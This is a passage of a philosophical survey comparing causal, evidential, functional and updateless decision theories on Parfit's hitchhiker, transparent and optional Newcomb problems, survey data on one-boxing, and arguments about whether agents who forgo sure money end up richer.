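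A defender of UDT can reply that the payment isn't a side effect in this sense. The driver is trying to find out whether she will get 1,000 dollars, and doesn't value a trustworthy disposition for itself. A traveller who could look exactly like a payer and then keep the money would average 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, 990 more than a real payer. But we have assumed that the driver's forecasts are equally accurate about everyone, so nobody can adopt that policy. Kate's benefits, by contrast, don't depend on anyone's forecast of her working hours.

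That explains why the traveller can't plan in advance to have the disposition without the payment, but not why he should pay once he has arrived. Parfit raises the same problem for Gauthier's deterrer, who carries out her threat because the value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. He asks, "So what?" The policy's value did depend on her willingness, but the attack has already happened.

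Arguing that CDT itself recommends adopting UDT doesn't help either. Shelly Kagan suggested a dilemma for Gauthier that applies here. If CDT is true, UDT is false, since they disagree about the act, and CDT's recommendation to adopt UDT can't make UDT true. If CDT is false, its recommendations aren't evidence for anything. Parfit adds that a demon might reward people for believing that no act is rational unless the agent wears a pink bow tie. That belief would be false even though it would be well worth having.

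This is a good reply to anyone who treats CDT's recommendation as a proof of UDT. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a theory is less plausible if its followers would do better to abandon it. Parfit rejects that claim too. He sees why we would like the best theory of rationality to recommend believing it, but says we have no right to assume that it does.

### Loyalty to an earlier self

Commitment theory, the July 2026 proposal described in the last section, combines FDT's recommendations with something like Parfit's verdict on them. It recommends even the sacrifice in Bomb* but doesn't count it as rational. The traveller at the cash machine can admit that he would be better off leaving, but he pays out of loyalty to the earlier self who committed him to paying. Commitment theory then studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational, and leaves the question of which choices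 are rational to decision theory.

Commitment theory makes paying easier to understand, since people do get up at six because they decided to the night before. But, as in the blackmail case, it gives no reason to pay to someone who never made the commitment. For example, if the driver simply thought the traveller was honest, and the traveller first hears of commitment theory at the cash machine, he has made no commitment that could give him a reason to pay.

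The rescued hitchhiker could now commit to paying, because the commitment will help him if he is ever stranded again. But a commitment that starts tomorrow would help him just as much then and save him 1,000 dollars today. CDT therefore recommends the commitment with an exemption for the present debt. UDT recommends paying, because the driver's forecast depended on what the hitchhiker would do at the cash machine, whether or not he had ever thought about commitments. Commitment theory agrees with UDT only for people who committed themselves in time.

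On this proposal, the reply is that people hardly ever face this problem, since nobody has been predicting us accurately enough to tell whether we had made the commitment. That may well be true, but it concerns how often the two theories give conflicting advice, and the traveller is asking what to do when they conflict.

The same proposal contains an objection to global CDT. Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for the 100 dollars if the digit is odd, and rewards payers if the digit is even. Before you know the digit, being a payer is still worth 4,950 dollars on average. Then you learn that the digit is odd, which means you never had any chance of winning. On your present information, the disposition to pay costs you 100 dollars. Global CDT therefore gives someone who is not already a payer no reason to become one, and that person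 will refuse.

The objection does identify a gap in MacAskill's definition. MacAskill defines the right disposition as the one that maximises expected utility, but doesn't specify whose probabilities to use or from what time. If we use the agent's present probabilities, global CDT recommends refusing to pay after an ordinary coin toss too. If we use the agent's probabilities from before learning the result, it recommends being a payer in both versions, because the agent was just as uncertain about the digit as about a coin. The fact that the digit was fixed matters only if we rely on what once had a real chance of happening. MacAskill could also accept that global CDT recommends refusing, but deny that this is a failure.

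### Whether the dispute is only about a word

The parties may seem to be arguing about a word. They agree that it is better to be someone who pays, that the traveller should bind himself if he can, and that a follower of CDT who expects to be stranded in the desert should turn himself into a different sort of agent. They still disagree about whether to call the payment "rational" or an irrational act that results from a rational disposition. People who doubt that there are objective facts about rationality may see little point in settling that.

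For some travellers the question is verbal. If a traveller has already made himself a payer, and will pay whatever anyone calls it, the label makes no practical difference to him. Nor does it matter to an engineer designing an agent that will cross the desert. She should build one that pays, and Parfit, MacAskill and Gauthier would all agree.

But suppose the traveller is standing at the machine and hasn't decided whether to pay. Someone who follows UDT will advise him to pay. Someone who holds the third view will say that it is good to be the sort of person who pays, but that he should keep the money. The driver's 1,000 dollars depend on his choice. Doubts about objective rationality don't help him, since he still has to choose.

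Suppose a traveller who is already disposed to pay reaches the city, where a chemist sells a pill that would remove the disposition. On the third view, he should be willing to spend anything up to 1,000 dollars on it, since the disposition has already got him out of the desert and now only costs him money. On UDT, he should not buy it at any price if the driver's forecast took the pill into account, because a traveller who would take it would probably still be in the desert. Both views recommend that, in the desert, he become someone who would refuse the pill, but they disagree about whether he should buy it once he is in the shop.

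## Why seeing the money makes two-boxing more persuasive

Keeping the driver's 1,000 dollars is easier to recommend once the traveller is safe in the city and knows it. Seeing inside the big box similarly makes two-boxing easier to recommend in Newcomb's problem. While the box is closed, there is a respectable argument for leaving the small box behind, and EDT recommends doing so on that basis. When the agent can see inside, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, so UDT and its relatives are the only theories discussed here that ever recommend leaving the small box.

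### When the choice stops being news

EDT ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had performed them. Let c₁ be the agent's probability that the big box is full if she one-boxes, and c₂ her probability that it is full if she two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000c₁ dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000c₂ + 1,000, so one-boxing is better when

c₁ − c₂ > 0.001

The left-hand side measures how much the choice reveals about the contents. With a closed box and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and one-boxing has an expected payoff 979,000 dollars higher than two-boxing. If the agent sees the million, c₁ and c₂ are both 1, and if she sees an empty box, they are both 0. Either way the difference is zero, and two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more.

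CDT uses the same probability for both acts whether or not the box is open, so opening it doesn't affect CDT's recommendation.

EDT's preference for one-boxing weakens gradually as the agent's information improves. Suppose a friend looks into the box and tells the agent whether it is full. The friend sometimes makes mistakes, independent of the agent's choice, and the predictor has forecast the agent's final choice with 99% accuracy. EDT then gives one-boxing the following advantage, which is the same whether the friend reports a full box or an empty one.

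| How often the friend is wrong | Advantage of one-boxing according to EDT |
|---|---|
| Half the time (so the report is worthless) | $979,000 |
| Once in 100 times | about $498,900 |
| Once in 1,000 times | about $89,150 |
| Once in 100,000 times | about −$11 |
| Never | −$1,000 |

For example, suppose a friend who is wrong once in 1,000 times says that the box is empty. If the agent one-boxes anyway, the friend has a 9% chance of being mistaken, because one-boxers rarely have empty boxes. A 9% chance of a million dollars is worth far more than the 1,000 dollars in the small box. EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the friend is wrong less often than about once in 99,000 times.

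### Paying not to look

An EDT agent who knows all this has a reason to avoid looking. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case they call Optional Newcomb. The big box is closed, and the experimenters will tell you what is in it unless you pay them one dollar. You then take either the big box alone or both boxes. The predictor is good at forecasting both whether you will pay and how many boxes you will take, and has filled the big box if it expected you to take only that one.

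An EDT agent can work out that if she learns what is in the big box, she will take both boxes whether it is full or empty. So if she looks, the big box is probably empty. If she pays to stay ignorant, she will one-box, and the big box is probably full. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, her expected payoff is $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't. She should therefore pay the dollar not to look, and would pay up to $979,000.

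Free information normally can't hurt a rational agent in this way. Suppose there is a prize of 100 dollars under one of two cups, with a 60% chance that it is under the left one. Choosing now is worth 60 dollars, and looking first is worth 100. More generally, let e be something the agent might find, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a once she has found it. Then

maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

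where both sums run over everything she might find. The left side is the value of choosing now, when she must pick a single act to cover every finding. The right side is the value of looking first, when she can pick the best act for each. She could always look and then ignore what she saw, so looking can't be worse.

This proof assumes that P(e), the probability of each finding, is the same whether or not the agent looks. In Optional Newcomb, an EDT agent's probability that the box is full is 0.99 if she stays ignorant but 0.01 if she looks. A CDT agent uses the same probability in both cases because looking can't change what's in the box. She would take both boxes either way, so she wouldn't pay even a cent to avoid looking.

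Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT because its followers would pay for a blindfold. An FDT agent doesn't need one, because she can look at the boxes and still act on the best policy. Their argument requires a predictor who takes the blindfold into account, as the one in Optional Newcomb does. Under the full-box rule, which they use for the transparent problem, a blindfold wouldn't help an EDT agent, because she would still take both boxes if she saw a full one.

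Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT, but they don't think Optional Newcomb is its worst problem. Before she looks, the agent expects her later self to make what she now considers the wrong choice. She would rather commit to one-boxing for free, and she pays not to look only because she can't.

If she could put down a 1,001-dollar deposit, refundable only if she leaves the small box behind, she would not need to avoid seeing what the boxes contain. Like the hitchhiker's 5,000-dollar penalty, the deposit would change the payoffs. One-boxing would leave her a dollar better off than two-boxing whatever she saw, so Guaranteed Payoffs would require it. EDT recommends making the deposit at any time before she looks, even after the predictor has left. CDT recommends it only if the predictor has not yet made the prediction.

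Isaacs and Levinstein contrast this with a case where avoiding information protects nothing. John's kidnappers have tossed a fair coin, and will torture him if it landed tails and release him if it landed heads. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is 90% likely to be red after tails and 90% likely to be green after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay a dollar to guarantee a red light in any later round. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

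According to Isaacs and Levinstein, if John doesn't pay, he should think torture is 90% likely. If he pays, the lights must be either red in both rounds, which still makes torture 90% likely, or green and then red, which makes it 50% likely. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his overall probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the coin has already landed and John will have no use for the information he is distorting. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning depends on a disputed view about how evidence works for someone who doesn't know which round it is.

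The comparison makes EDT's behaviour in Optional Newcomb look less foolish. Paying not to look is a crude way of binding yourself, like keeping chocolate out of the house. But it still costs money, and a UDT agent doesn't need to pay. Under the full-box rule, she even gains slightly from seeing the boxes, because she can then follow the conformist's policy.

### The friend who can see inside

CDT's defenders think that EDT already goes wrong when the box is closed, by recommending one-boxing. They can argue this from the open-box case, where EDT agrees with them. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) suggests imagining that the big box has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see what it contains but can't signal to you. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows that you would get 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes, and she would tell you so if she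 could. You already know what she would advise, so waiting to hear it seems pointless, and CDT's defenders conclude that you should take both boxes now.

To get from the friend's knowledge to your decision, this argument needs the principle that if you ought to choose the same act whatever you might find out, you ought to choose it now. A version of this is known as the sure-thing principle. Without some restriction, it would justify absurd choices. For example, a student could reason that whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, she will be happier not having studied. It doesn't follow that she shouldn't study, because studying affects whether she passes.

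The principle therefore applies only when the act doesn't affect the fact. Yudkowsky's statement of the causal theorists' version requires that the choice can't causally affect the fact. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, since nothing you do can change what your friend is looking at. EDT also requires that the choice isn't evidence about the fact, and Newcomb's problem doesn't meet that condition while the box is closed. FDT requires that the fact doesn't depend on the output of your decision procedure, but a good prediction does depend on that output.

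Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every theory has its own version of the principle, so appealing to it can't settle which theory is right. This shows that the friend's argument shouldn't persuade someone who already accepts EDT or FDT, but not that the three versions are equally plausible. The friend is meant to give us a reason to find the two-boxer's version more plausible. She knows everything you know about the predictor, as well as what is in the box, and she would like you to take both boxes. An EDT agent who one-boxes knowingly does the opposite of what a better-informed friend would advise.

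Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has tried to undermine the idea behind two-boxing with a case he calls Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The small box is empty, and the big one contains 100 dollars if the predictor expected you to one-box. After choosing, but before you see what you won, you must bet on whether the prediction was correct. If you bet that it was, you win 25 dollars if you are right and lose 75 if you are wrong. If you bet that it wasn't, you win 75 if you are right and lose 25 if you are wrong.

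| Plan | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, then bet that the prediction was correct | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, then bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, then bet that it was correct | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, then bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, you are almost certain that the prediction was correct, so you should bet that it was. If you also expect that you were predicted to one-box, CDT allows you to one-box at the first stage. But then you are following the plan in the first row of the table, which pays 50 dollars less than the plan in the last row whatever the prediction was. Two-boxers say that you should never choose an act when you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that this principle should also apply to sequences of acts, and that CDT's failure to respect it there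 leaves the original principle unmotivated.

Schwarz replies that you should choose the best option available in the decision you currently face. When you choose between the boxes, you can't also choose how you will bet later, so you have to treat your later self like another person. You and your later self are then like two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who would both do better if they both cooperated, but neither can make that happen alone.

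This defence of two-boxing is consistent. Like his argument about blackmail, it relies on the restriction that an agent should compare only outcomes it can still bring about. Someone who thinks a choice settles a whole policy will reject that restriction in both cases.

### Which answers fit together

The friend can see what is in the box, so for her the question of which choice leaves you richer has a certain answer. Guaranteed Payoffs would require you to act on that answer if you shared her knowledge. The argument therefore shows that you can't accept all of the following:

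- You should one-box when the big box is closed.
- Guaranteed Payoffs is true, so you should take both boxes when you can see what is in them.
- If you should take both boxes whatever you might see, you should take both before you see anything.

Each of the main theories gives up one of these claims.

| Theory | Big box closed | Big box open and full | What the theory gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
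| CDT | Take both | Take both | One-boxing when the big box is closed |
| EDT | Take the big box only | Take both | Doing now what you should do on every possible finding |
| UDT, under the full-box rule | Take the big box only | Take the big box only | Guaranteed Payoffs |

People who think one-boxing is a rational policy but an irrational act recommend the same acts as CDT, and the evidential version of Meacham's theory gives the same recommendations as UDT. Nobody seems to defend taking both boxes when the big box is closed but only one when the million is visible.

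UDT's defenders would sometimes act on what a friend told them. Suppose the predictor forecast what you would do without any help, and your friend then blurts out what she has seen. Your reaction to her remark didn't influence the prediction, so the best policy is to one-box if she stays silent and take both boxes if she speaks. Here UDT gives the same recommendation as EDT and satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs. It recommends leaving the money only if the predictor forecast how you would respond to learning what is in the box.

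### Going back up to the attic

Defenders of UDT can use the comparison between closed and open boxes to argue against people who one-box but accept Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose that your great-grandfather, who was good at predicting people, died long before you were born and left the two boxes in an attic for you. You bring the closed box downstairs, leaving the 1,000 dollars where they are, and open it. If there is a million dollars inside, you won't lose it by climbing the stairs again. If there is nothing inside, going back still gets you 1,000 dollars. Either way, Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to go back for the other box.

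But someone who would go back for the other box ends up with both. If your great-grandfather was trying to predict how many boxes you would finally take, he will have left the closed box empty for such a person. Taking only the closed box therefore helps you only if you still leave the other one alone after opening the closed one. By then you know exactly what you are giving up, just like someone who one-boxes when both boxes are transparent. So anyone who finds one-boxing sensible when the box is closed but foolish when it is open has to explain why seeing the contents makes such a difference.

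On EDT's explanation, your choice is evidence about what is under the lid only until you lift it. The value of one-boxing declines gradually as a friend's reports become more reliable, which shows that lifting the lid has no special significance in itself. However, a follower of EDT who saw the problem coming would pay up to $979,000 to have someone lock the attic behind her.

Many people one-box for the simpler reason that one-boxers get rich. That reason still applies when the box is open, because under the full-box rule nearly everyone who goes home with a million would leave the visible 1,000 dollars behind. To justify switching to two-boxing, a one-boxer needs to care about what a choice indicates and not just about which kind of person does well.

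### What people choose

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked 931 philosophers about the ordinary Newcomb problem, 31% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 21% one-boxing. About half of the rest said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that in David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, the figures were about 40% for two-boxing and 31% for one-boxing. Among philosophers who took a side, the share of two-boxers was about 60% in 2009 and 56% in 2020.

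Other groups are less inclined to two-box. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that philosophy undergraduates in the PhilPapers survey split roughly evenly, though only 75 of 217 took a side. Theists and readers of LessWrong favoured one-boxing.

Several studies have also asked people outside philosophy, and *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* summarises them before adding two of its own.

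| Study | Participants | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 readers who wrote in | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |

The magazine's readers had chosen to reply and had just read arguments for both answers. The 1979 experiment was tiny, and some participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to prevent this by replacing the predictor with a computer program, which supposedly forecast each participant's choice from a database. Most participants still one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something even though they don't believe they can.

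In the newer work, most participants favored one-boxing in the first study, but most favored two-boxing in the second, which did more to rule out the idea that choices affect the past. These results suggest that people two-box more often when they clearly understand that their choice has no such effect. Causal decision theorists say that you should take both boxes but hope to learn that you took only one, since that would mean you were probably rich. But the participants who two-boxed didn't distinguish between what they wanted to choose and what they wanted to learn they had chosen, so their reasoning wasn't quite the same.

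There seems to be no published survey or experiment on the transparent version. Yudkowsky and Soares say the most common view is that taking both boxes is rational, but they give no figures. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated less often when they knew the other player's move than when they didn't. As in Newcomb's problem, the selfish choice pays more whatever the other player has done. The comparison is loose, though, because the other player was not a predictor, and people may cooperate out of fairness or trust.

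A better test would randomly assign people to see a closed box, a visible million or a visibly empty box, and tell them exactly what the predictor had forecast. This could measure how much seeing the contents changes people's choices. If people took both transparent boxes but still thought that the hitchhiker should pay, their intuitions about the two problems would conflict. The test couldn't show which choice is rational, just as a majority of philosophers favoring two-boxing doesn't make it correct. People's answers to imaginary problems may also differ from what they would do with a million dollars in front of them.

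Yudkowsky and Soares think such a conflict already exists and counts against relying on intuition here. They point out that the transparent problem draws attention to the money left in the box, while the hitchhiker's story draws attention to death in the desert and betraying someone who saved your life. Since the two problems have the same structure, they suspect that these details explain why people answer them differently.

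Two-boxers can argue instead that the open box helps people see that their choice doesn't affect its contents, which is also true when the box is closed. Someone looking at the money is unlikely to think her choice will put it there or take it away, and the studies of the ordinary problem suggest that clearing up this confusion makes people more likely to take both boxes. One-boxers can reply that seeing the money also draws attention away from the prediction that determined whether it would be there.

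## Whether agents who give up sure money end up richer

Many one-boxers think results matter more than intuitions about boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares make this their main argument for FDT. A competent predictor can work out that followers of CDT and EDT would take both transparent boxes, and that followers of FDT would leave the $1,000 beside a visible million. The big box is therefore nearly always full for FDT's followers and empty for the others. Since FDT's followers get more utility, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude FDT is the better theory.

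They add that supporters of all three theories could agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They argue that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

Critics don't deny that one-boxers often leave with more money on average. Schwarz says explicitly that they do, but he denies that this average is a good test of a theory of choice.

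### One population, three comparisons

Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face the transparent problem under the full-box rule, and the predictor is correct for 99% of each group. Then 990 one-boxers and 10 two-boxers see a million dollars, and the rest see an empty box. The one-boxers might always take only the big box, or they might be conformists, who take both boxes when the big one is empty. The table gives the average winnings for each policy.

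| People compared | Always one-box | Conformists | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $990,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Those who see a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those who see an empty box | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers end up about 979,000 dollars poorer than one-boxers on average, but never poorer than one-boxers who saw the same box contents. Under the full-box rule, followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT when the big box is full. When it is empty, FDT and UDT also recommend taking both boxes, so followers of all three theories get the same amount. Schwarz's claim that followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT in both cases is therefore right only for the full box.

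Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and both comparisons can be useful. Suppose a vaccine gives everyone a sore arm but nearly always prevents a disease. Among people who caught the disease, the vaccinated are slightly worse off because they also had a sore arm. The same is true among people who stayed healthy. The vaccine is still worth getting for people who could catch the disease, because it makes them much less likely to catch it. But someone who has already had the disease and can't catch it again would get only a sore arm from the vaccine.

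UDT's defenders think an agent looking at the boxes should reason like someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, because her policy affected what she was likely to see. Critics think she is like someone who has already had the disease. Both sides agree about the winnings, so comparing them can't settle the disagreement.

Each theory is bound to do best on its own comparison. UDT selects the policy with the highest average payoff over everyone. CDT recommends taking both boxes, which can't do worse than any other choice among people who see the same contents. Schwarz suggests testing theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and says that selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test. He admits he can't prove that this test is more adequate.

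The two comparisons can differ much more sharply. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing the victim 1,000,000 dollars, unless the victim pays 1,000. She runs the program only if she expects payment, but she wrongly expects it from 0.09% of people who would refuse. Out of 10,000 people who would pay, she blackmails all of them, and they lose 10 million dollars in total. Out of 10,000 who would refuse, she blackmails 9, who lose 9 million in total. A policy of refusing therefore saves an average of 100 dollars per person she considers. But among people who receive the threat, those who refuse each lose a thousand times as much as those who pay.

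### What the claim is about

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what they measure. Sometimes they discuss how much utility agents who follow FDT get, and sometimes how much an agent would average if it faced the same dilemma repeatedly. Elsewhere they refer to expected utility without saying when the agent forms the expectation, or count what the agent would get in other worlds. MacAskill thinks they usually mean that using FDT will get an agent the most utility over its lifetime.

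MacAskill replies that this makes FDT a decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Those rules can be excellent without defining winning. He also doubts that FDT would be the best procedure. Nobody could constantly do the calculations that any of these theories requires, and he is glad to rely on rules of thumb instead.

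In the comments on the same essay, Demski answers by asking which output would be best for an algorithm to give in response to particular inputs. This question concerns one response to one situation, so it doesn't matter that nobody could follow FDT all day. His answer makes the claim more precise and deals with the point about rules of thumb. But a critic can still ask why the best output for an algorithm, averaged over all the situations in which a predictor might examine it, should be the best act for someone who has already seen the money.

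A parent's hopes should also depend on what the parent knows. MacAskill says that if long-dead predictors had filled his daughter's closed boxes and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. The same is true of transparent boxes. A mother waiting at home should hope her daughter is a conformist, because a conformist has probably found a million dollars. A mother standing next to her, who can see the million too, should hope she takes both boxes.

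### "Why ain'cha rich?" with the boxes open

In the transparent Newcomb problem, followers of EDT can't taunt followers of CDT with "Why ain'cha rich?", because they end up poor too. Followers of UDT can still ask both groups that question.

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play about the two older theories, lists some replies that causal decision theorists can make. Its Professor Causey works in a building where the electrical outlets scan people's brains to predict who will touch them. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it gives him a shock when he does, and would give him a worse one if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it plays a pleasant melody if he touches it and does nothing otherwise. Touching it is better either way, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. Visitors who don't touch the outlets get no shocks. One reply on his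 behalf is that every outcome available to someone like him involves a shock, so he needn't be embarrassed about choosing the milder one.

This reply is especially persuasive when the boxes are open. A two-boxer who sees an empty box knows that she had no way of leaving with a million dollars. Elga notes that when the box is closed, opponents could appeal to Arif Ahmed's different notion of which outcomes are available. But once the contents are visible, even followers of EDT agree that her choice is between nothing and 1,000 dollars. She can't get a million now, even if, as UDT's defenders can say, she would probably have seen a million if she had been a conformist.

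Some philosophers use the argument from success even here. Gallow's review of an essay collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes a version in which an evil genius gives you a cheque in an envelope. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay her £1,000, and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. Her predictions are right 60% of the time. Gallow reports that Ahmed defends paying on the grounds that people who pay tend to end up with more money. Preston Greene defends paying even if you can see through the envelope that the cheque is for £1,000.

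Whether success supports Greene's advice depends on what the genius tried to predict. Suppose she forecast how you would react to seeing the small cheque. Of 1,000 people who would pay on seeing it, 600 get the large cheque and keep all of it, while 400 get the small cheque and gain nothing, because they give up its full value. Their average gain is £600,000. Of 1,000 people who would refuse, 400 get the large cheque and 600 get the small one, for an average gain of £400,600. Payers do much better on average, although everyone who refuses gains at least £1,000. If she instead forecast how you would react to the large cheque, paying when you see the small one would not raise your average gain, and UDT would recommend keeping your money.

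### Hostile environments and fair problems

Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to consider how an agent's dispositions affect the choices it will face. An engineer might want to know which decision rule would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime, but the answer depends on where the agent will live. If someone is going to give followers of FDT a choice between bad and worse options, and followers of CDT great ones, the engineer shouldn't build an agent that follows FDT. MacAskill imagines a world that burns FDT's followers at the stake, but a fine would be enough to change which agents do better. In the population of 2,000, conformists are on average 979,010 dollars richer than two-boxers, so a larger fine on everyone who follows UDT would make the two-boxers richer.

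Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every situation. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", under which people choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them for following it and punished everyone else. Causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's predictor similarly rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she punishes anyone who takes both boxes, however they reach that decision.

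Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while followers of other theories might win. The punishment depends only on what people do, but it still seems unfair to her. A better comparison would be with a CDT follower playing against his own copy. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find a suitable counterpart for every unfair problem.

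Schwarz objects that the phrase "depends only on" hides the original disagreement. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on a box's contents, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT's followers do better in the long run in many fair problems, but thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

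In the discussion under MacAskill's essay, Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares "dropped the ball" on this point. He thinks they could have used one-player game trees like cousin_it's, where there is no way to make a player lose money just for following UDT.

Game trees suggest defining a fair problem as one in which any two agents with the same policy have the same chance of each payoff, whatever theory led them to that policy. By this definition, the transparent Newcomb problem is fair if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone, while a problem in which people are burned for their decision theory is unfair. Game trees also help explain the trouble with Fiona's copy. The copy's move always matches hers but doesn't always match another player's, so other players face a different tree.

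A causal decision theorist could accept this definition, since it doesn't mention any theory. But the definition makes UDT's success in fair problems trivial, because if payoffs depend only on policy, an agent with the best policy is bound to do best on average. The causal decision theorist can agree with that and still say that a rational agent should choose the act that is best given what it now sees. So UDT's defenders can define fairness without begging the question, but they still need an argument that the agent with the best average is the most rational one.

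### Procreation

Schwarz gives another case in which he thinks followers of FDT do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that having them would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant probability that the man wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its followers have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

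Suppose the man values a childless life at 100, a miserable one at 50, and not existing at 0. FDT then recommends having children if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that he wouldn't exist if FDT recommended otherwise.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the case is inconsistent, because if the father's choice had to match the son's, a son who chose not to have children would never have been born. The commenter thought that if the match is only likely, followers of FDT still do better because they are more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be imperfect, but couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better.

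The commenter's argument works for families that hand down their decision theory. If everyone in a family follows CDT, the father has no children, so there is no son who could benefit from staying childless. But the man in Schwarz's case is deciding what to do given that his father followed FDT. Sons of such fathers are equally likely to be born whichever theory they follow themselves, and those who follow CDT are happier. The son's disposition therefore doesn't explain why he exists, whereas a conformist's disposition does explain why she sees a million dollars.

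Schwarz says the problem is that FDT asks what would happen if FDT in general recommended an act, not just if this agent were disposed to choose it. It is less clear that UDT has this problem. If the father and son ran the same program with the same information, its output would determine both choices, and UDT would also recommend having children. But a real father and son know different things, so a policy could assign them different acts. They also have different goals, since each wants to avoid his own misery. Demski acknowledges in his comments on MacAskill's essay that one-player trees, where UDT's standard is clearest, don't address games with several players. So Procreation is a problem for UDT only if two people who follow the same theory are in effect making a single decision.

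A critic can avoid this complication by replacing the father with a predictor. Suppose a fertility clinic agreed to create the man only if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected him to have children. A policy of having children is worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, and a policy of staying childless is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. UDT therefore recommends having children, even though he already exists and having them will make him miserable. Its defenders can now say that people with his policy do better on average, because his own disposition affected whether the clinic created him. The case resembles that of the person who must cut off a leg thirty years after waking up, and critics will object to it for the same reason.

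### Theories that recommend replacing themselves

Another version of the argument from success doesn't require the two sides to agree on how to measure success. It relies on Demski's point, in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that followers of CDT and EDT would often do better by their own standards if they switched to FDT, while followers of FDT would keep their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect followers of the correct theory to endorse using it.

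Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite its own decision procedure on Monday and knows that it will face transparent boxes later in the week. If the predictor will examine the agent on Tuesday, becoming a conformist will cause her to predict one-boxing. CDT therefore recommends the change, which raises the agent's expected payoff from 11,000 dollars to 990,010. But if she examined the agent on Sunday, nothing it does on Monday can affect her prediction. Leaving the small box behind could only cost the agent 1,000 dollars, so CDT recommends a procedure that still takes both boxes in that case.

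| When the predictor examines the agent | Expected payoff for a UDT agent | Expected payoff for a CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Tuesday | $990,010 | $990,010 |

The rewritten agent's choice depends on when the predictor collects her evidence, regardless of when she announces her prediction or fills the box. If she fills it on Friday using a brain scan from Sunday, the agent will still take both boxes, and the predictor will probably have left the big one empty. CDT therefore never recommends a complete conversion to UDT. It recommends becoming an agent that takes account of predictions based on evidence collected after the change but ignores those based on earlier evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and think it can be rational to treat the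 two cases differently. EDT recommends a broader change that also covers Sunday's predictions, as long as the agent hasn't yet seen what is in the boxes.

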